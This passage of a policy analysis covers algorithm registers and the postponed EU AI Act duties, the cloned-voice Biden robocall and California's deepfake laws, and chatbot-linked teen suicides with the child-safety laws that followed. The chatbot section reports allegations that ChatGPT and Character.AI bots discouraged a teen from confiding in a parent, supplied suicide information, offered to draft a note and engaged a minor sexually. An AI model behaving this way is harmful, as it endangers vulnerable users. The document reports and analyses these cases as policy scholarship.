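An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems a government uses. An entry typically gives the system's purpose, its legal basis, the data it uses and the role of human staff. Amnesty International recommended one in 2021 as a remedy for the benefits scandal, and the Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022. The scandal strengthened the case for a national register, but Amsterdam had already opened a city register in September 2020, before the parliamentary committee reported.

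The Dutch register covers algorithms generally, so it could include a system like Robodebt. An entry for the tax authority's model would also have helped if it had listed nationality among the indicators. But agencies write their own entries, and publication was voluntary when the register opened. The tax authority gave its regulator a false answer about nationality in 2017, so a voluntary entry from the same period might well have omitted it. Crash reporting also relied on self-disclosure, and Cruise's reports were incomplete.

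### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The developer must then manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. A model like the Dutch one would probably count as high-risk, since its purpose was to predict which applications were wrong. But the wording leaves room for an agency to argue that such a model only picks files for a human to check and does not evaluate eligibility.

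Public bodies must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. They have to describe:

- how, for how long and how often they will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do to them
- who will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

In an honest assessment of the Dutch model, the agency would have had to explain how staff could oversee a score without seeing the reasons for it. But the agency does the assessment itself and sends the result to a regulator, and it does not need the regulator's approval. The assessment also would not have changed the law that let officials reclaim a family's whole benefit over a small mistake.

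The evidence that the Dutch scandal shaped these provisions is mixed. The timing is weak evidence that it led the European Commission to list public benefits as high-risk. The Commission proposed the Act with that listing in April 2021, three months after the Dutch cabinet fell, but it had published its plans for regulating high-risk AI in February 2020, the same month a Hague court struck down SyRI, another Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The scandal is more closely linked to the impact assessment, which was missing from the Commission's draft. Critics cited the scandal as a harm that the draft would fail to prevent. Amnesty International asked for a binding assessment in October 2021, and the European Parliament added one to its version in 2023. The scandal was clearly part of the argument for this duty, but the duty might have been adopted without it.

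### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved them in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The impact assessment also moves to December 2027, according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained* (2026).

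In late 2026, a European benefits agency has no duty under the AI Act to assess a risk-scoring model before using it. The Act's bans on practices such as some forms of social scoring do apply, and the amendments added a ban on nudification tools. General privacy law, which the Dutch regulator used, also remains in force. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance.

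Supporters of the delay wanted to prevent legal uncertainty, in the European Parliament's words. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that the amendments were meant to reduce the regulatory burden and address acknowledged implementation problems. The argument is serious because European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that developers would use to show compliance, and some countries had not named their regulators. The steamboat law of 1838 had the same gap, since it set no test for boilers.

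The case against the delay is that people on benefits go another 16 months without the new protections, while organisations that prepared for August 2026 gain nothing from having done so. If a system causes harm slowly, people are also unlikely to notice the gap in time to close it, since the Dutch model ran for about five years before the scandal became public. The reasons for delay also don't apply equally to every duty. A developer may need a technical standard to show that a system is accurate enough, but a benefits agency can write down whom its system affects and how they can complain without one. The EU could have kept the original date for that part of the assessment, at least for agencies that build their own models and already hold the information.

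### Australia's unfinished response

The Royal Commission's influence on Australian proposals is much easier to trace, because ministers and MPs cite its report. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Most concern legal advice, debt collection, complaints and the conduct of public servants, but two concern automation. Recommendation 17.1 is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. Recommendation 17.2 is that it consider having a body monitor and audit such decisions. Both would cover an averaging formula, because neither is limited to AI.

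The government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. A new appeals tribunal opened in October 2024, and the law that created it restored the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body the Commission wanted back. The government also introduced a bill to let the Ombudsman's investigators inspect agencies' computer systems remotely, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*.

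Australia does not yet have a general framework for automated decisions. The government consulted on one in 2024 and early 2025, and in mid-2026 it gave the Attorney-General the job of developing it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A narrower rule is due to take effect on 10 December 2026. Under an amendment to the Privacy Act, organisations will have to disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs to make, or help make, decisions that significantly affect people. The term "computer program" would include Robodebt, but a general notice in a privacy policy would not show a recipient how the department had calculated a particular debt.

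Automation is spreading to other benefits. In June 2026, Santow (a former Human Rights Commissioner) and Sacher (2026) criticised a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme for allowing automated decisions with few safeguards. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore* that Parliament passed the bill in August amid denials about automation.

On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to carry out recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable. The bill would also generally forbid agencies to automate judgements that the law leaves to an official's discretion. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, according to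 Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

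## Cloned voices and election deepfakes in the United States

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats in the state received a phone call in which President Biden seemed to tell them not to vote. The recording was a deepfake, meaning audio, a picture or a video made or altered with AI to pass for a genuine record of a person. New Hampshire's attorney general announced an investigation the day after the calls, whereas Robodebt's victims waited years for officials to admit a problem. The federal telephone regulator then applied a 1991 law to cloned voices, and California passed two laws on election deepfakes. A federal judge has since ruled against both, one because it conflicted with a federal statute and the other because it restricted free speech.

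### The call and the people behind it

The voice asked people to save their vote for November, saying "Your votes make a difference in November, not this Tuesday," according to iNFOnews' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. This was false, since voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) found that the caller ID falsely pointed to the treasurer of a committee that was asking people to write Biden's name on the ballot. Biden had not entered the primary, after a dispute within the party over its date.

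Investigators could trace the calls because each phone company knows which company passed a call to it. An industry group that traces calls worked backwards to Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls onto the network, and its customer, Life Corporation. The trace did not identify who had ordered the calls. In late February a New Orleans magician told NBC News that he had made the recording for Steve Kramer, a political consultant, and Kramer admitted it. CBS News reports that the job cost $150. Kramer later testified that he meant the calls as a warning about AI in campaigns, which he said had too few rules.

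### A 1991 law and the word "artificial"

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone calls under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. According to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024), the Act forbids calls to home lines that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's prior consent, with some exceptions. A similar restriction covers mobile phones and emergency lines. Congress wrote these words in 1991 with recorded sales messages in mind and did not define "artificial".

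On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC issued a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what an existing law means. It reasoned that the Act's restrictions on artificial voices cover cloned voices because voice cloning artificially simulates a human voice, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FCC rules that consent is required for AI-generated voices in outbound calls* (2024). Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) notes that the restrictions apply even when an employee is on the line choosing what the cloned voice says, so a company cannot use the employee's involvement to argue that the call is not artificial.

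Goodwin's *FCC Confirms AI-Generated Robocall Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA* (2024) stresses that the ruling clarified the Act without expanding its prohibitions or definitions. An agency cannot add to a statute, so the FCC needed a reading that the existing words would support. With that reading, it could put the ruling into effect immediately. The FCC had already suggested the same reading in a November 2023 inquiry, two months before the robocall, as JD Supra points out. This resembles Kingdon's window of opportunity, in which a proposal is ready when an event occurs, although here the opportunity arose in an agency rather than in Congress.

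*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains that robocalls with AI-generated voices remain legal if the caller follows the same restrictions as for any recorded message. The FCC (2024) therefore overstated its ruling when it announced that it had made these voices illegal in robocalls. The ruling confirmed that state attorneys general could use the Telephone Consumer Protection Act against cloned voices. Recipients can also sue, for $500 a call or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

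However, the Act requires callers to have consent but does not require their messages to be true. A campaign would break it by sending an accurate message in a cloned voice to mobile phones without permission, but could comply while sending a misleading message in the same voice to people who had agreed to receive its calls. Campaigns and other non-commercial callers may also send up to three artificial or recorded messages to a home landline in 30 days without consent, provided they identify themselves and let people opt out. The ruling does not apply to a human impressionist speaking live or to a fake video on social media.

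### Fines, settlements and an acquittal

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The agency based the fine on the Truth in Caller ID Act, a 2010 law against faking a phone number to cause harm, not on the February ruling. Because the offence was faking the number, Kramer could have faced the same fine if he had hired a human mimic. Lingo Telecom had agreed in August to pay $1 million for failing to check the caller ID information properly.

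The cloned voice mattered more in a civil suit that the League of Women Voters and several voters brought against Kramer, Lingo, Life Corporation and a third company, Voice Broadcasting Corporation. The plaintiffs relied on the 1991 Act and voting rights law. The companies settled, and a court order against Kramer ended the case. According to the League of Women Voters, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting acknowledged in their settlement that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

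State prosecutors charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, one of each for 13 residents who had received the call. A Belknap County jury acquitted him on all counts on 13 June 2025, as the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) reported. The defence had argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a straw poll without the national party's approval. It also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the recording never gave Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. Juries don't give reasons, so we can't tell which argument worked, but neither concerned AI. The state already had laws against both things Kramer seemed to have done, and the prosecution failed because of the details of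 an unusual election.

### California's two laws

California's laws followed a different incident. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement with "parody" in the title. In it, an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice called Harris a "deep state puppet". Elon Musk reposted the video, which gained more than 100 million views. Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that it should be illegal and promised to sign a bill within weeks. This account comes from Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a legal group representing some of the laws' challengers.

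Newsom signed AB 2655 and AB 2839 on 17 September. Legislators had introduced AB 2655 in February, six days after the FCC's ruling and before the Harris video appeared, but the video seems to have sped up both bills and influenced their content. Kohls's lawyers say in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* that legislators worked with Newsom's office to replace AB 2839's exemption for parody with a requirement to label it.

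The two laws required different parties to act, but both applied to "materially deceptive content", meaning digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. They covered, for example, a fake reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of election.

| | AB 2655 | AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Online platforms with at least a million users in California | People who distributed or republished the content |
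| Main duty | Let users report deepfakes, reply within 36 hours, remove some within 72 hours and label others | Do not distribute deceptive election content |
| Parody | Exempt | Allowed only with a label saying it had been manipulated |
| Main period | From 120 days before an election to election day | From 120 days before an election |
| Who could sue | Candidates, officials and government lawyers | Also anyone who received the content |
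| Remedy | Court order | Court order, damages and legal costs |

California's AB 2655 would not have covered the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, because it regulated online platforms and not phone lines. AB 2839 covered audio, and California cited the Biden call as a reason for the law.

### AB 2655 and the immunity of platforms

Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the laws. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, the lawyer Kelly Chang Rickert, the video site Rumble and Musk's company X Corp. later also sued. The court combined the cases as *Kohls v. Bonta*. The defendant, Rob Bonta, is California's attorney general.

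AB 2655 failed because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. This federal statute generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. Judge John Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025, and Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues (2026) set out his reasoning in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*. Nobody disputed that X and Rumble were online services or that the posts came from users, so the case depended on whether AB 2655 treated the companies as publishers. Mendez held that it did, because removing a post is a publisher's decision, adding a label resembles editing, and the reporting system existed to support both. The reporting duty also conflicted with another part of Section 230, which protects companies that give users tools to filter content.

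California argues that the law left platforms no editorial choice and therefore did not treat them as publishers. Once someone reported a covered deepfake, the platform had to remove or label it, whatever its views. Kurtzberg and colleagues reply that the immunity applies, because a state that penalises a company for leaving up a user's post is punishing a publishing decision. Their reply seems stronger. Platforms would also have had to make difficult judgements about what was deceptive and what was parody. Mendez noted that at least 866 people counted as candidates in the 2026 elections, and a platform could not be expected to know everything they had or hadn't said.

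*Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, bars the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble. It does not decide whether AB 2655 also violates the right to free speech. California then agreed with the other challengers not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 covers, so it can now enforce the law against almost no one.

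The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 19 September 2025. The appeal concerns only AB 2655. The state filed its main brief in January 2026, and the challengers replied in March. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's record of the case ends there and lists no appeal decision.

### AB 2839 and the parody label

AB 2839 took effect as soon as Newsom signed it, but Mendez temporarily blocked it 15 days later, on 2 October 2024, before that year's presidential election. His final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), came on 29 August 2025. It held that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and was unconstitutionally vague.

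AB 2839 restricted speech by subject, because it applied only to elections, and by point of view, because it penalised fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. American courts are especially suspicious of such laws and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

California met the first half of this test because Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He gave the New Hampshire call as an example of the danger. But the law punished content that was merely "likely" to do harm, and let almost anyone who received it sue. Defamation law, by contrast, requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and the injured person has to bring the case. Mendez suggested narrower options. California could prohibit only false speech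 that actually interferes with voting, or only provable falsehoods about matters such as the date and place of an election. It could also let only injured candidates sue, or pay for public education.

The judge also thought California had given too little attention to fact-checking, and mentioned Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts. This is a reasonable response to a video on X but a poor one to the Biden call, because a phone call cannot display a correction and this one went out two days before the vote.

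The parody label failed for a separate reason. California said satire was safe if it carried the label, but the required text was so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law vague because it is hard to predict what harms a candidate. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and anger others. At the hearing, California's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video broke the law.

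The order protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. In theory, California could still enforce AB 2839 against others, who could cite the federal court's detailed opinion in their defence.

### Speed, reach and survival in court

The FCC acted quickly because it needed no votes in Congress, but it was limited to the scope of a law about unwanted calls. Its ruling is also not certain to last. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about faxed advertisements under the same 1991 Act, that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. A judge could now decide whether a cloned voice is "artificial" without deferring to the FCC. The FCC's ruling would probably survive because it fits the ordinary meaning of the word, but courts would be more likely to reject an interpretation that stretched an old term further.

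California wrote its own definitions and could regulate videos, platforms and individual users, which let it write a rule broad enough to cover satire. A statute limited to lies about how and when to vote would stand a better chance in court and could arguably have covered the Biden call, which told people they would lose something in November by voting on Tuesday. It would not have covered the Harris video, which gave no false information about voting. A rule written after an incident therefore depends heavily on which incident its drafters have in mind. The New Hampshire call presented a fairly narrow problem, while the Harris video drew California into regulating political satire, which receives some of the strongest protection in American law.

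Section 230 protects platforms from state removal duties even when the content is plainly false, so narrower wording would not save AB 2655. Congress can change that. In 2025 it ordered platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, but it has passed no equivalent for elections. States are still trying to regulate election deepfakes, and in January 2026 the Vermont legislature had the AB 2839 opinion on file for its own bill, S.23. Before the November 2026 midterms, Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* found no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among state laws, so campaigns and AI developers had to work with rules written for other problems.

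## Chatbots, teenage suicides and state child-safety laws

Teenagers' conversations with chatbots are usually private. The parents of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine discovered how much their sons had confided in chatbots only after the boys had died by suicide. Both families sued, and their accounts influenced laws in California and New York on how chatbots may behave towards children. No court has decided whether a chatbot caused either death.

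### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died in February 2024. He had used Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, for about ten months. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court. Google had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders. Garcia alleged that chatbots had posed as a therapist and a romantic partner, drawn her son into sexual conversations and failed to get him help when he mentioned suicide.

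Character Technologies expressed sorrow and pointed to new safety features, including a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line. In court it argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots say. Google said it had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, and she allowed claims that the app was a defective product to proceed. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the decision did not establish whether they were.

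The case never went to trial because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish. Legislators soon cited the settlements as a reason to act, for example in the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. By then Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18.

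### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They alleged that he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to rely on it as a confidant, and that his chats rose from a few dozen a day in January to about 300 a day by April. In their account, ChatGPT discouraged him from talking to his mother, gave him information about suicide and offered to draft a note. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. In a later version of the complaint, they added that OpenAI had relaxed its rules so that ChatGPT would continue conversations about suicide that it had previously refused.

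OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. On the day the family sued, the company had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degrade, but it did not say that this had happened in Adam's case.

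Press accounts sometimes report allegations as fact. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) states as fact that Adam died after receiving tips from ChatGPT, while *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) calls the coaching alleged. Forlini's wording is more accurate because the case is still open.

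At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that they could share evidence and legal rulings, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by December. One of the newer plaintiffs, the father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib from Lebanon, told KQED that ChatGPT had persuaded his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

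The plaintiffs are applying ordinary product liability law, as the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out. They must show that the product was defective and that the defect contributed to the harm. Chat logs are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without it, because suicide usually has several causes and some of these teenagers were already in distress. Kaminski's argument for preventive rules, that they avoid disputes over causation, is especially strong here.

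### SB 243 and the vetoed AB 1064

Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, after Garcia sued and before Adam Raine died. The bill applies to companion chatbots, which it defines to include general assistants that can meet a user's social needs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The company must also have a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From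 July 2027 it must report each year how many crisis referrals it issued. As with NHTSA's crash reports, this count won't be enough to calculate a rate, because companies don't have to report how many people used the chatbot.

New York already had a similar law. WSHU (2025) reported that it requires companies that offer AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to a crisis centre and remind them every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

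On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a broader bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm or sexual conversations. Newsom supported the aim but feared that the bill could amount to a ban on minors using these products. His concern was reasonable, because a developer can make a model less likely to produce a harmful sentence but can hardly show that it is incapable of producing one.

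### Adam's Law

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks returned in 2026 with SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September. The text names it Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July.

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | None; extra duties apply if the company knows the user is a minor | Determine each user's age, or give everyone the protections for children |
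| Risk assessment | None | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot; the company must also reduce the risks it finds |
| Default settings for minors | Reminder at least every three hours | No lasting memory of conversations, no push notifications, one hour per session, two hours per day |
| Crisis protocol | Prevent suicide content and refer users to a crisis service | Also, if a threat to a child is credible and imminent, alert a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line |
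| Parental controls | None | Parents can change each default and block access for children under 16 |
| Independent audit | None | By January 2029 or before first release, whichever is later, then every two years |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation | Public prosecutors, for up to $15,000 per affected child; harmed children, for their actual losses |

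Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes the two routes California will use for chatbots. For an app, the company requests an age signal from the phone's operating system. The operating system collects the user's age when someone sets up the account, and shares only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. Where no signal is available, as is often the case in a web browser, the company must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Draft regulations under that law allow face scans, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but don't allow companies to rely on users simply stating their age. The app route looks weaker, because if a child gives a false age when setting up a phone, the phone will send the same false signal to every chatbot app.

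The rules on memory depend on age. For users under 16, a chatbot may not use earlier conversations in later ones unless a parent allows it. A user of 16 or 17 can reopen a stored conversation, as long as the company does not use it to build a lasting profile. The ban does not cover information that a company needs to keep the child safe.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot that is talking with a child from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be human or conscious, using disproportionate flattery, encouraging emotional reliance, or discouraging the child from taking breaks or telling an adult about a health or safety problem. "Reasonable measures" is a more workable test than the one in AB 1064, since a company can comply even if its chatbot sometimes does one of these things.

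Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, and nothing in its text delays the deletion beyond 1 January 2027. The replacement duties start six months later. In between, the general crisis protocol will still apply, but California will have no companion-chatbot rule requiring break reminders or measures against sexual content for children. The legislature could have avoided this gap by keeping the old duties until July.

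### Which duties answer the lawsuits

SB 243 fits the Setzer case better than the Raine case. Garcia alleged that chatbots had posed as people and engaged her son in sexual conversation, and the law addresses both. But Adam Raine probably didn't need a reminder that ChatGPT is a machine. Requiring chatbots to refer users to a crisis service might not have helped him much either, because according to OpenAI, ChatGPT had already referred him more than 100 times. SB 243 also requires a protocol to prevent suicide content, but like the steamboat law of 1838, it sets no test of whether the precaution works.

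Several duties in Adam's Law correspond to what the Raines alleged, most clearly the rule against discouraging a child from confiding in an adult. The limits on time and memory address long, intimate use and the weakness that OpenAI admitted. For older teenagers, the law names a cap on the number of turns in a conversation as one safeguard that could justify leaving memory on.

The law only partly addresses the parents' allegation that OpenAI flagged messages and did nothing. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the law lets a company connect the child to a crisis line instead. It also limits early alerts to children whose accounts are linked to a parent's. If a company learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least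 three years. This addresses a complaint by Garcia, who told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character Technologies had withheld some of her son's last messages as trade secrets.

Other parts of the law address harms beyond those in the two deaths. Companies may not sell the personal information that a chatbot gathers about a child, or use personal information from the child's chats to target advertising, though they may show ads that match an interest in goods or services the child expressed in the same session. The risk assessment has to consider discrimination and financial harm, and the audits cover every duty in the law. However, a company does not have to report a child's death to the state. Adam's Law requires only a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the company and, by 2028, another for complaints to the attorney general. NHTSA, by contrast, gives a carmaker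 five days to report a fatal crash.

### OpenAI at the negotiating table

In 2025 OpenAI favoured federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI. By January 2026 it was working with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, on a California ballot initiative about chatbots and children. Business groups preferred the ordinary legislative process. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), opposed the bill unless it was amended but welcomed the subject's return to the legislature.

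Forlini reports that Ann O'Leary, a policy executive at OpenAI, worked with the bill's three authors. A person familiar with the talks described them as sometimes intense. OpenAI told legislators how its models work and argued that ChatGPT differs from social media because it has no endless feed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. OpenAI supported the final bill, and O'Leary predicted that it would set the standard for young people's safety.

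It is hard to tell how much the companies changed the law, because Forlini's source would not identify the points in dispute. One visible result is an exemption from most of the law's duties for companies that exclude children, such as Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18. These companies must still check ages and publish how they do it, although Forlini describes the exemption as full.

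OpenAI also had commercial reasons to support the law. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, so it had already paid for some of what the law requires, and its competitors will now have to do the same. The cost is a larger share of revenue for smaller companies. *AB 2023*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a companion bill, records a complaint from the American Innovators Network that the costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups. The Children's Advocacy Institute objected that the bill did too little for children. The final law delays audits until 2032 for companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. The delay partly addresses the network's complaint, but a small companion app could pose more danger to a child than a large general assistant.

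### New York's twelve prohibited features

On 28 October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which bars companies from providing twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to minors from 1 January 2027. California instead requires companies to assess and manage risks. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Hochul read at the signing from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died.

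| Feature prohibited in New York | Closest rule in Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | Reasonable measures against such claims |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | Covers romantic interest and claims of a special relationship |
| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | None for opinions |
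| Flattery or sycophancy | Covers only excessive praise |
| Unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions | None |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Lasting memory off by default |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature | Regular notices that it is AI |
| Other features simulating companionship or deceiving minors, if the attorney general adds them by regulation | None |
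| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Reasonable measures against encouraging most of these |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | Covers hiding use and discouraging a child from confiding in an adult |
| Putting user engagement ahead of safety guardrails | None in these terms |
| Sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material | Reasonable measures against similar content |

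A company can provide these features to a user only after checking that the user is not a minor. It must offer more than one way to check, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It may rely on a user's own statement only if the user says they are a minor. New York thus in effect requires companies to find out whether a user is a minor. Most state companion laws protect minors only when a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild.

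The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, compensation, and the destruction of unlawfully collected data and algorithms trained on it. The law does not give families a new right to sue or require a risk assessment, an audit or an alert to parents.

New York's bans are simpler to state than California's duties but harder to obey. If a 15-year-old asks for comments on an essay and the chatbot replies, "I think your opening is wonderful," that could count as a personal opinion, and perhaps as flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The attorney general can write regulations to clarify this, but companies had only nine weeks between the law's signing and its start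 date.

New York's limit on chatbot memory could work against the law's purpose. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, New York bars the chatbot from using that information on Wednesday. California makes an exception for safety, and New York should have done the same, because a warning sign may become clear only across several conversations.

### How chatbots respond in a crisis

A Common Sense Media survey found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). Common Sense Media campaigned for New York's law. The research organisation RAND found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

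In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, McBain and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide and had 13 clinicians rate how dangerous a direct answer to each would be. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies. ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to the very-low-risk questions and never to the very-high-risk ones. Between those extremes, none of the three chatbots distinguished levels of risk as the clinicians did.

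Dedicated companion chatbots seem to do worse than general assistants. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots by posing as teenagers in health emergencies, including suicidal thoughts. General assistants responded appropriately about 83% of the time and companions about 22%. Both studies used short exchanges with models that companies have since replaced. They provide little evidence about the months-long conversations described in the lawsuits.

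In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On a set of difficult test conversations about self-harm, it rated 91% of an updated model's replies as acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. The improvement is substantial, but OpenAI chose the test and defined what was acceptable.

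Because serious danger is rare, even an accurate detector will produce many false alarms. If 150 of 100,000 young users (0.15%) were in danger, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 142 users who were in danger and 999 who were not, so only one alert in eight would be correct. California's requirement of a "credible and imminent" threat should mean that parents get fewer false alarms, but also that some children in danger are missed.

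### Do reminders, limits and age checks help?

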